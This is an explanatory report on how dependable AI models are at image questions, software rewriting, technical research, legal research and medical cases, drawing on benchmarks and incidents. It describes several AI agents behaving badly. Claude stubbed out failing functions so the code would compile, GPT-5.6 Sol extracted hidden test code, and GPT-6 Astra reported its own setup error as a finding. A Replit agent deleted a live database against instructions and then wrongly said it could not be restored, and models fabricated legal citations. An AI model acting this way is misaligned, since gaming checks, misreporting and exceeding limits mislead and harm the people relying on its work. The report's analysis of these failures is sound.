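Human scores depend heavily on how people view the pictures. Kang and colleagues collected 960 questions from ten existing benchmarks and reduced each to two answer options. Participants averaged 81.0% when they read the question first and had as long as they liked. They averaged 66.9% when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. Of the 20 models tested, six beat the untimed human average and 13 beat the 80-millisecond average. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%.

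Each model also correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. Many of these involved a small object in a large photograph. Participants saw the pictures at most 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in. People scored 60.6% on questions from V\*, a benchmark of this type, although its creators had reported a human score of 98.95% on the full set. Those misses probably have more to do with the display than with eyesight. Someone checking a model's work on a laptop may have the same problem.

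GestaltBench is difficult for people even without such limits. It has 2,813 images in 12 groups, each with something broken up, disguised or hidden, plus 800 ordinary animal photographs for comparison. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample of 120 of the difficult images. The 11 models averaged 18.7% on the full set, and the best scored 29.7%. The models identified 78% of the animals in the ordinary photographs.

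Some of the groups test knowledge as well as vision, such as those with Chinese idioms merged into a single character or abstract portraits of people the viewer has to name. The best model scored 78.5% on mirror-image text, compared with 37.1% for people. It was also ahead on animals reduced to sparse black-and-white patches, by 88.2% to 71.4%. The top model score was above the human average in four of the 12 groups. But each human average comes from just 35 answers, and in one of the four groups the lead was little more than one point.

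### Do different models share the same blind spots?

HumanVQA suggests that models mostly don't all fail on the same easy questions, so using one to check another may help. On each of 518 questions, at least 85% of people answered correctly when they had the question first and unlimited time. Eleven of the stronger models all got 261 of these right. Only two questions were missed by nine or more of the eleven, and the other 255 were missed by between one and eight.

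This probably understates how much the models have in common. "Stronger" here means at least 72% accuracy, and most of the eleven are small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and LLaVA-1.5. The two-option format also hides shared failures. If none of the eleven could make out the relevant detail in a picture and each guessed independently, nine or more would be wrong only about 3% of the time (67 of 2,048 possible outcomes). It would take around 60 such pictures to produce the two shared failures that Kang and colleagues found, so their count could be missing dozens of shared blind spots. The 261 questions that all eleven solved are more solid evidence, because eleven guessers would all be right only once in 2,048 times.

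Models shared far more of their failures when they had to come up with their own answers. Before GPT-6 Astra joined HumanSightBench, all eight models had failed 461 questions (16%) on all three tries, including 62% of the counting questions. Judging by their individual scores, the seven models besides Astra in the final results would all have missed only about 1.5% of the questions if their failures were independent. That gap is too large to be chance, though the comparison is rough because the earlier line-up was slightly different and some of the 461 questions may have wrong answer keys or wording that misleads every model.

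Zhang and colleagues write that the successes of their six models overlapped only weakly, and that no item was solved by all six. But the models had just 30 successes in total, so at least 55 of the 85 items were solved by none of them.

Models differ in their strengths. On GestaltBench, GPT-4o recognised 152 of 321 animals drawn with keyboard symbols, while GLM-5V-Turbo, the best model overall, recognised none. A model's rank on one group of images did not reliably predict its rank on another. On HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max overall but lower on reading text. The evidence suggests that nearly all models share a few weaknesses, especially in counting crowded objects and finding hidden shapes, and that many other weaknesses are specific to individual models.

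Whether the models give the same wrong answer also matters for checking their work. Guo and colleagues found that when at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, but the same reason can lead to different answers. On the picture with 106 matching rings, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Another model answered 171 once and 150 twice, and the other two gave numbers between 16 and 39. Anyone comparing these answers would know that something was wrong, but not what the right number was. With "cirto" and the fox, all four models gave the same wrong answer every time, so consulting a second model would only have added false confidence.

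Disagreement between two models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It is weakest when the picture contradicts what its setting suggests, as with a misspelled label, and on yes-or-no questions, where two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. A second model is likely to catch more errors if it comes from a different company and answers the question without seeing the first model's reply. For a count, it should give its own number, because a model asked only to confirm "56 rings" may confirm it even if it is wrong.

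## How dependable are the models at programming and technical research?

Models can now finish programming jobs that would take a small team a year, as long as something outside the model catches their mistakes. They do much less well when their work can't be scored automatically. Programming is easier to check than picture reading, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

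Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Over 11 days in May 2026, its creator used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines. He chose Rust because its compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program, rejects several kinds of memory error that had repeatedly crashed Bun.

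Sumner spent about three hours with Claude preparing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, two looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies didn't see the reasoning behind the code and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

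None of the code worked at first. After one reorganisation, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. In the first full test run, 972 of nearly 4,200 test files failed. Two days later, 23 were failing. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days, and when he saw a recurring mistake he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

The tests mattered more than the reviewing copies, which came from the same model and would probably miss the same errors. Bun's tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the old and new versions in the same way. On Linux they made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner accepted the new version only after every test passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were actually running, and read much of the new code beside the old. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates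 that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions (faults that the old version didn't have), which the team has since fixed. One occurred because the translated code put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of released programs. The released version therefore lacked that step, although the debug builds that programmers use during development still worked. Another came from a placeholder number that Claude had left in the code, which lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. More than a million checks had missed both faults.

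Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and the comparison with three engineers is his guess. There is some outside evidence that the Rust version works in practice. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun's version number in his copy of Claude Code. The Rust version also fixes 128 reproducible bugs from the old one.

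This job was close to ideal for a model because the old program defined almost everything the new one should do, while most programming work has no such reference.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

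The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. The human times come mostly from skilled contractors new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would often need less than 27 hours for the same task.

An even chance of success is too low for most work. To estimate what the same model could do more dependably, suppose that it has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. "Failing" here means making a mistake that the model doesn't later repair. The chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is then

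P = 0.5^(t/27)

and the longest task with a success rate of P is

t = 27 × ln P / ln 0.5

This corresponds to a 2.5% chance of failure per hour.

| Success rate wanted | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which makes it possible to test the assumption on earlier models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | METR's 80% horizon |
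|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 9 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min | 42 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 53 min | 1 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | 2 h 7 min | 55 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min |

Assuming a constant failure rate is too optimistic for all five models. A constant rate implies that a model's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon, but for these models it is between 10% and 26%. At those ratios, a model with a 27-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of between 2.6 and 7 hours, not 8.7.

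The 99% figure is far less certain. METR estimates both horizons from a smooth curve fitted to each model's results, in which the odds of success fall as a power of task length. If the curve for a 27-hour model had the same slope as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, its 99% horizon would be about 18 minutes. With Claude Opus 4.6's slope, it would be 43 seconds. Both numbers are calculated from assumed slopes, not measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

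### Some tasks always fail

The constant-failure model is inaccurate mainly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on an older set of tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on each run, six runs would all give the same result for only one task in 32.

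A made-up case shows how such differences shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent's tasks are split evenly between two kinds, and its 50% horizon is 100 hours for one kind and one hour for the other. Within each kind, the failure rate is constant. Over all the tasks together, its 50% horizon would be 4 hours 54 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, which is close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. A user can't tell from the overall horizon which kind a task belongs to.

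Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Giving a model 5-minute jobs instead of half-hour ones may also make little difference to its success rate on each job.

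The time horizons have wide margins of error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in the same update, mostly because of changes to the tasks and random variation between runs. Only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. METR had considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the earlier set of tasks, so the newest models needed the much longer tasks added in the November update.

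A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test. In one run, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Such runs don't show whether the model could have done the task without exploiting a flaw.

The growth in horizons is still real. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, attributes the increase mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. A model that notices a mistake can often recover from it, as Claude did thousands of times while rewriting Bun.

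### Would the person who asked accept the work?

METR uses programs to score most of its tasks, but it has found that agents do substantially worse when scored on the quality of the whole result. Several other organisations now grade models by whether a user would accept their work.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's change into the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November.

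OpenAI studied its own staff's use of agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

That 46% is well below what METR's horizons would suggest. A model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on 93% of three-hour tasks if its failure rate were constant over time, and on 79% if its success curve were as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's. Part of the gap may come from how people estimate task length. An OpenAI researcher knows the company's code, so a task that takes that researcher three hours might take one of METR's contractors much longer. But even if it took the contractor 15 hours, the expected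 success rates would be 68% and 59%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure is an estimate and the models may differ. Still, it suggests that everyday research tasks are harder for agents than test tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch marked each result against a list of requirements, the same standard it applies to staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

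*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

Partial scores make models look closer to producing finished work than they are. If an article has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 82%, it would do so 14% of the time, which is still too rare to rely on. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements and missing the hard ones, so the real odds could be worse.

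The lack of an acceptable result on any task is less damning than it sounds. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can already do lowers their scores, as it did in Humanity's First Exam. A human employee would also normally get comments on a first draft and a chance to revise it.

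### Why passing the tests is not enough

A test checks only the behaviour its writer thought to specify, but the person who asked for the work usually wants much more, some of it too obvious to write down. During the Bun rewrite, Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile. Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile but do nothing, and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the work to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours. Without the later tests, a program full of empty functions would have counted as a success.

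Even a complete set of tests can't measure how easy the code is for the next programmer to understand and change. Maintainers have to work with a change for years, so a fix that works but is convoluted may not be worth accepting.

Deciding what to test is often the harder problem in research. In Epoch's October study, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Because the code ran and produced numbers, an automatic check for a finished experiment could easily have passed it, and spotting the mistake required someone to question why so many answers were missing.

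METR has seen similar weaknesses in judgement. When METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it misread subtle instructions in a few difficult tasks and chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended piece of research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November tests, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

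These judgements depend on the graders, who may disagree with one another or prefer their own house style. But METR, Epoch and OpenAI, which have different reasons for testing models, all found that the models are broadly strongest when the task states clearly what counts as success, and weaker when part of the job is to work that out.

### When an instruction is the only safeguard

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people build programs by describing them. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted his live database, including records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

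The missing safeguard was a separation between test and live data. The agent had permission to delete live data, and only an instruction prohibited it from doing so. If it had had access only to a test copy, the same mistake would not have affected the real records.

The Bun rewrite had a smaller version of the same problem in 2026. About two minutes after Sumner set the agents to work on all the files, one copy of Claude ran a command that temporarily sets aside unsaved changes. Another ran a command that restores them, and one then ran a command that discards unsaved changes. The copies shared one working folder, so they interfered with each other's work. Sumner banned the commands and later divided the agents among four folders, which limited how many could interfere with one another.

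The agents then began running Bun's heaviest tests, some of which write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. He said the agents needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide, so he had the operating system limit their memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Cases like these don't show how often agents make destructive mistakes. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times agents with similar access worked without incident, and nobody publishes that number. The count of failures is also incomplete, because a company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to announce the failure. Lemkin's case became famous partly because he was posting about his experiment as it happened. The 19 regressions in Bun may also be an undercount, because they include only the faults found so far.

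## How dependable are the models at legal work?

In 2025, AI products scored higher than lawyers on legal research questions, but about one in five of the AI answers was wrong. Some wrong answers cite cases that do not exist or misrepresent real ones. Courts around the world have issued more than 2,300 decisions about court papers containing errors like these.

### Two hundred research questions

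Exam results are a poor guide to how well a model would perform in a law office. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that early models earned passing grades in core law-school courses, but that models have often scored below the average student at a top school on open-ended questions. A practising lawyer must also find the relevant law and cite its source.

In July 2025, Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and to three products built for lawyers: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes the questions as typical of private practice. One sample question in Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* is whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations. Another is how many of the 50 states require a uniform application form for hospital financial assistance.

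Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions as the AI tools, under the same instructions, and could use any resource except generative AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, graders checked whether each answer was substantially correct, supported by citations and easy to understand. Xira reports that the lawyers scored 71% on correctness, Midpage 79%, Alexi and ChatGPT 80%, and Counsel Stack 81%.

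With 200 questions, a score near 80% has a sampling error of about 5.5 points either way, so the scores don't reliably rank the four products. Their nine-point lead over the lawyers is probably real, but only just large enough to rule out chance. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* also reports that the AI products struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations.

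The AI scores may overstate how well the industry's tools perform. Companies chose whether to take part, the market leaders were absent, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. The scores may also understate current performance, because the test is more than a year old and ChatGPT now runs on much stronger models.

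An earlier Vals study, from February 2025, covered document work such as summarising, building chronologies and redlining (marking up changes to a contract), according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that lawyers beat every AI tool at redlining and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Only one AI tool attempted the EDGAR task. Vals concluded that the tools did better than lawyers in easy cases and worse in complex ones.

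In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) argues that a high score means little if the tasks don't reflect how legal work unfolds. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, but the point is sound. Each research question in the Vals test stood alone, but a brief (a written argument to a court) may depend on dozens of legal statements, so the risk of error adds up, as in any long task.

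A tool that makes mistakes can still save a lawyer time. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI tools raised the productivity of upper-level law students by about 30% to more than 100% on tasks such as drafting and analysing letters and complaints. How much of that gain a law firm would keep depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a tool cuts the time needed to write a memo from four hours to two. If the memo cites 20 cases and each takes six minutes to verify, checking them takes another two hours and cancels the saving.

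### Four ways to get the law wrong

Courts in the United States and England follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite past cases to support their arguments. internetcases' *Pro se litigant cited AI hallucinated cases but court found no harm* describes a bankrupt man who represented himself and relied on AI for arguments and citations. One of the cases he cited did not exist, another contained nothing close to what he claimed, and a court had since vacated a third, cancelling its legal effect.

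The best-known error models make in legal work is citing cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

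Newer models have not steadily reduced fabricated citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* measured fabrication across OpenAI's GPT models. The rate fell substantially between GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1, from November 2025, did significantly worse than those versions, at 6.57%. If each citation independently had that chance of being fabricated, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one fabrication. Newer models also cite more cases, and less familiar ones, which take longer to check.

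A real case cited for something it doesn't say is harder to catch, because a quick search confirms that the case exists. In a letter, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) examined a motion that quoted a real case, *Deutsch*, as saying, "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." *Deutsch* is about a request for an arrest warrant, and the judge couldn't find the quoted sentence in any case from Delaware or elsewhere.

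Outdated law can pass an even closer check. The text of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion, did not change when the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2022, so a model could quote it perfectly and still be wrong about current law. Someone checking the citation has to read the case and look up how later courts treated it.

An answer can also rely on valid law from the wrong jurisdiction. California refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, while Florida enforces many of them. A model that answers a Florida employee's question with a California case may describe the case accurately but still give bad advice.

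Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) ranked the errors in court decisions up to mid-December 2025. Fabricated citations were the most common, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. The ranking probably exaggerates the share of fabricated citations, since they are the easiest to detect.

### What looking things up can fix

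Many legal research tools look for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The software turns the lawyer's question into a search.
2. It pulls matching passages from a database of real cases and statutes.
3. It gives the passages to the model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

This makes invented cases much rarer, because the model can copy a citation from the text it is given, and ordinary software can check that each cited case is in the database.

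The other three errors can still occur. A judgment often sets out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and if the search returns only that passage, the model may present the argument as the court's ruling. An overruled case matches a search as well as it did before it was overruled. Legal publishers record which decisions later courts have overruled, but these records help only if the tool checks them. A search based on similar wording may also rank a California case first for a question about Florida.

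A Stanford team led by Varun Magesh tested commercial research tools of this type in 2024 and found hallucination rates between 17% and 33%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the same range from the version published in 2025. The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if the source it cited didn't support it, so the figures cover much more than invented cases. Vals later found about 20% of answers wrong, but it tested different products with different questions and scoring, so we can't tell from the two studies whether the tools improved.

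Companies that sell legal AI tools have become more careful about what they promise. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin compared vendors' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed, then backtracked at least implicitly. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The appeals court warned that even tools from trusted legal companies carry a risk of errors.

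### The correction that kept the errors

A recent Delaware case, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, shows how such errors get into a brief and how hard they can be to remove. The dispute was about paying legal fees in advance, and the plaintiffs' lawyer was a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, one of the state's largest firms. The judge, Lori Will, described what happened in a July order (Will, 2026).

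The lawyer filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day he admitted that he had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He blamed the oversight on a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief, in which he removed the quotation marks from the false statements but left the inaccurate descriptions in place.

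For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for a principle about the financial interests of people who manage companies. The decision is about spending corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. When the defendants objected again, the lawyer complained that they should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will later wrote that there was "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer submits false citations.

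*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that on 13 November a court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. He had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not recheck them. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, a search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. His clients won the dispute itself in February.

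The firm's written policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training. Brinsa writes that Will treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and spared the firm a penalty. The safeguards had not kept the errors out of the brief, because nobody with the authority to stop the brief had read the cases it cited.

The lawyer had used AI to help draft, condense and revise his arguments. Tools that only polish prose can also introduce errors, since a small change of wording can make an accurate summary false. Social Science Space found that the tools named in court decisions even included Grammarly, a writing assistant.

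Government lawyers have made similar mistakes. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and then told the court that he had submitted a draft by accident, without mentioning that the errors came from AI. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have set out to use AI.

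### Who appears in the database

Charlotin began collecting court decisions on fabricated material in April 2025. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). To be included in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a decision must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and the court must find or imply that someone relied on invented content. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed.

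Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, broke down the 1,492 US entries in the database on 12 October:

| | US entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Neither (experts, judges, prosecutors and others) | about 20 | 1% |

Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who says people turn to free or cheap AI tools because most Americans can't afford a lawyer. *Pro Se Automation* found that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run level of about 11%. These litigants are therefore heavily over-represented in the database, though it also covers state courts, which the 16.8% figure leaves out. They may use AI more often than lawyers do, or find it harder to check the results, but the data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

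Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. Of the 587 in total, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Someone in that case had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law they were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up.

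The number of cases worldwide now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, a little over halfway through the quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. GPT-5.1 came out before the decline began, so the Princeton study's less encouraging result for that model doesn't contradict him.

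Late reporting explains some of the fall. Between 10 October and 23 November the database grew by 150 cases, from 2,184 to 2,334. At most 117 of the new entries could have come from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older cases added late. The third-quarter figure will probably rise in the same way. The fourth-quarter drop looks too steep for late reporting to explain all of it, but next year's count is needed to confirm this.

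### What the count leaves out

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings involve AI. If US lawyers had used AI in 100,000 filings in 2026, the 361 entries would be about one in 280 of those filings, compared with about one in 28,000 if they had used it in ten million. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but his data can't confirm it.

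Software that claims to detect AI-written text is little help in finding the true number. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 complaints, the documents that open a civil case, from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* explains that such studies are difficult because detectors are more likely to flag the work of people who are not native English speakers, and because paraphrasing AI text cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6% in one study. Even a perfect detector would only find AI-written filings, most of which may contain no legal errors.

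The number of errors is just as uncertain as the number of filings. Many lawsuits settle before a judge rules on anything, so their false citations may never appear in a decision. Some lawyers withdraw a bad filing quickly, and some judges ignore a false citation that doesn't affect the result. An increase in entries can also mean that courts have started checking filings more closely.

Counts also depend on how a case is defined and which places are included. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a tracker run by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 UK cases in October, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a Bureau of Investigative Journalism search of published judgments that found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales this year. That search also covered undisclosed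 AI use and other problems, such as AI-generated witness statements. Neither total measures how often British lawyers make these errors.

### Why courts catch so many of them

Opposing lawyers look for weaknesses in a court filing, and a false citation is an unusually useful one to find because it discredits everything else in the document. It is also easy to check, since cases have names, dates and numbers, and anyone with access to a legal database can look one up in minutes. In the *Deutsch* example, the opposing lawyers told the court that the motion contained made-up authority, and the judge searched for the quoted sentence without finding it.

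Courts can also make the person responsible for false citations pay for the work of finding them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found fabricated authority in one company's filings and held that all five lawyers who had signed them had broken the rules. Such orders give opponents a reason to check citations and leave a public record that databases like Charlotin's draw on.

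Checking the models' legal work takes up other people's time. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts a New York appeals court's warning that opponents and judges may spend "countless hours separating fact from fiction". Checking works badly when the opponent has no lawyer, or when a cited case is real but misdescribed and nobody has time to read it.

Much legal work never reaches an opponent who would look for mistakes. Clients usually trust a letter of advice, and both sides of a contract want the deal to go through. If an AI tool drafts a clause that is void in the state where the contract applies, the mistake may stay hidden until the parties have a dispute years later. A doctor's notes or a consultant's report may get even less scrutiny, because their readers usually want to use them and have no reason to prove them wrong.

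## How dependable are the models in medicine?

The best models now outscore doctors in some tests that supply a complete written description of a patient. They are less dependable at reading scans and at finding out what a patient hasn't mentioned. In a trial of 2024 models, people who consulted a chatbot about a set of symptoms did no better than people who looked things up in their usual way. A large trial in Kenyan clinics found that a model improved clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans on paper, but did not find a clear improvement in patients' health.

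### Complete cases and missing facts

Medical licensing exams are now too easy to show which of the leading models is better. Bean, Payne and colleagues report in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that models score nearly perfectly on them. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, whereas a doctor has to decide which tests to order and what to do next.

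*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested those decisions on 150 primary-care cases. It compared physicians with four general-purpose models and Doctorina, a specialised medical product. The first two columns are scores out of 100.

| | Choice of tests | First treatment | Answers rated poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 | 4.7% |
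| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 | 5.3% |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 | 5.3% |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 | 6.7% |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 | 14.0% |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 20.7% |

The study was built around Doctorina, but Claude Opus scored slightly higher, so favouritism towards the product can't easily explain why the general-purpose models beat the physicians. But the scoring scale was exploratory, and it may have favoured long answers that mention every reasonable test, which a busy doctor is less likely to write.

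An average score doesn't show how much harm the bad answers could do. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) measured this with 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at a teaching hospital. A panel of 29 physicians marked each possible action as helpful or harmful. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarises the results for 20 models and four tools that look up medical sources. Depending on the system, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the answer left out something the patient needed. Omissions are easy to miss because everything the answer does recommend may be correct.

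Models also lose accuracy when they have to request the facts of a case. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gave 32 models 20 complex blood-cancer cases. Each case ran from the first visit to long-term treatment, and the models could request one piece of information at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%.

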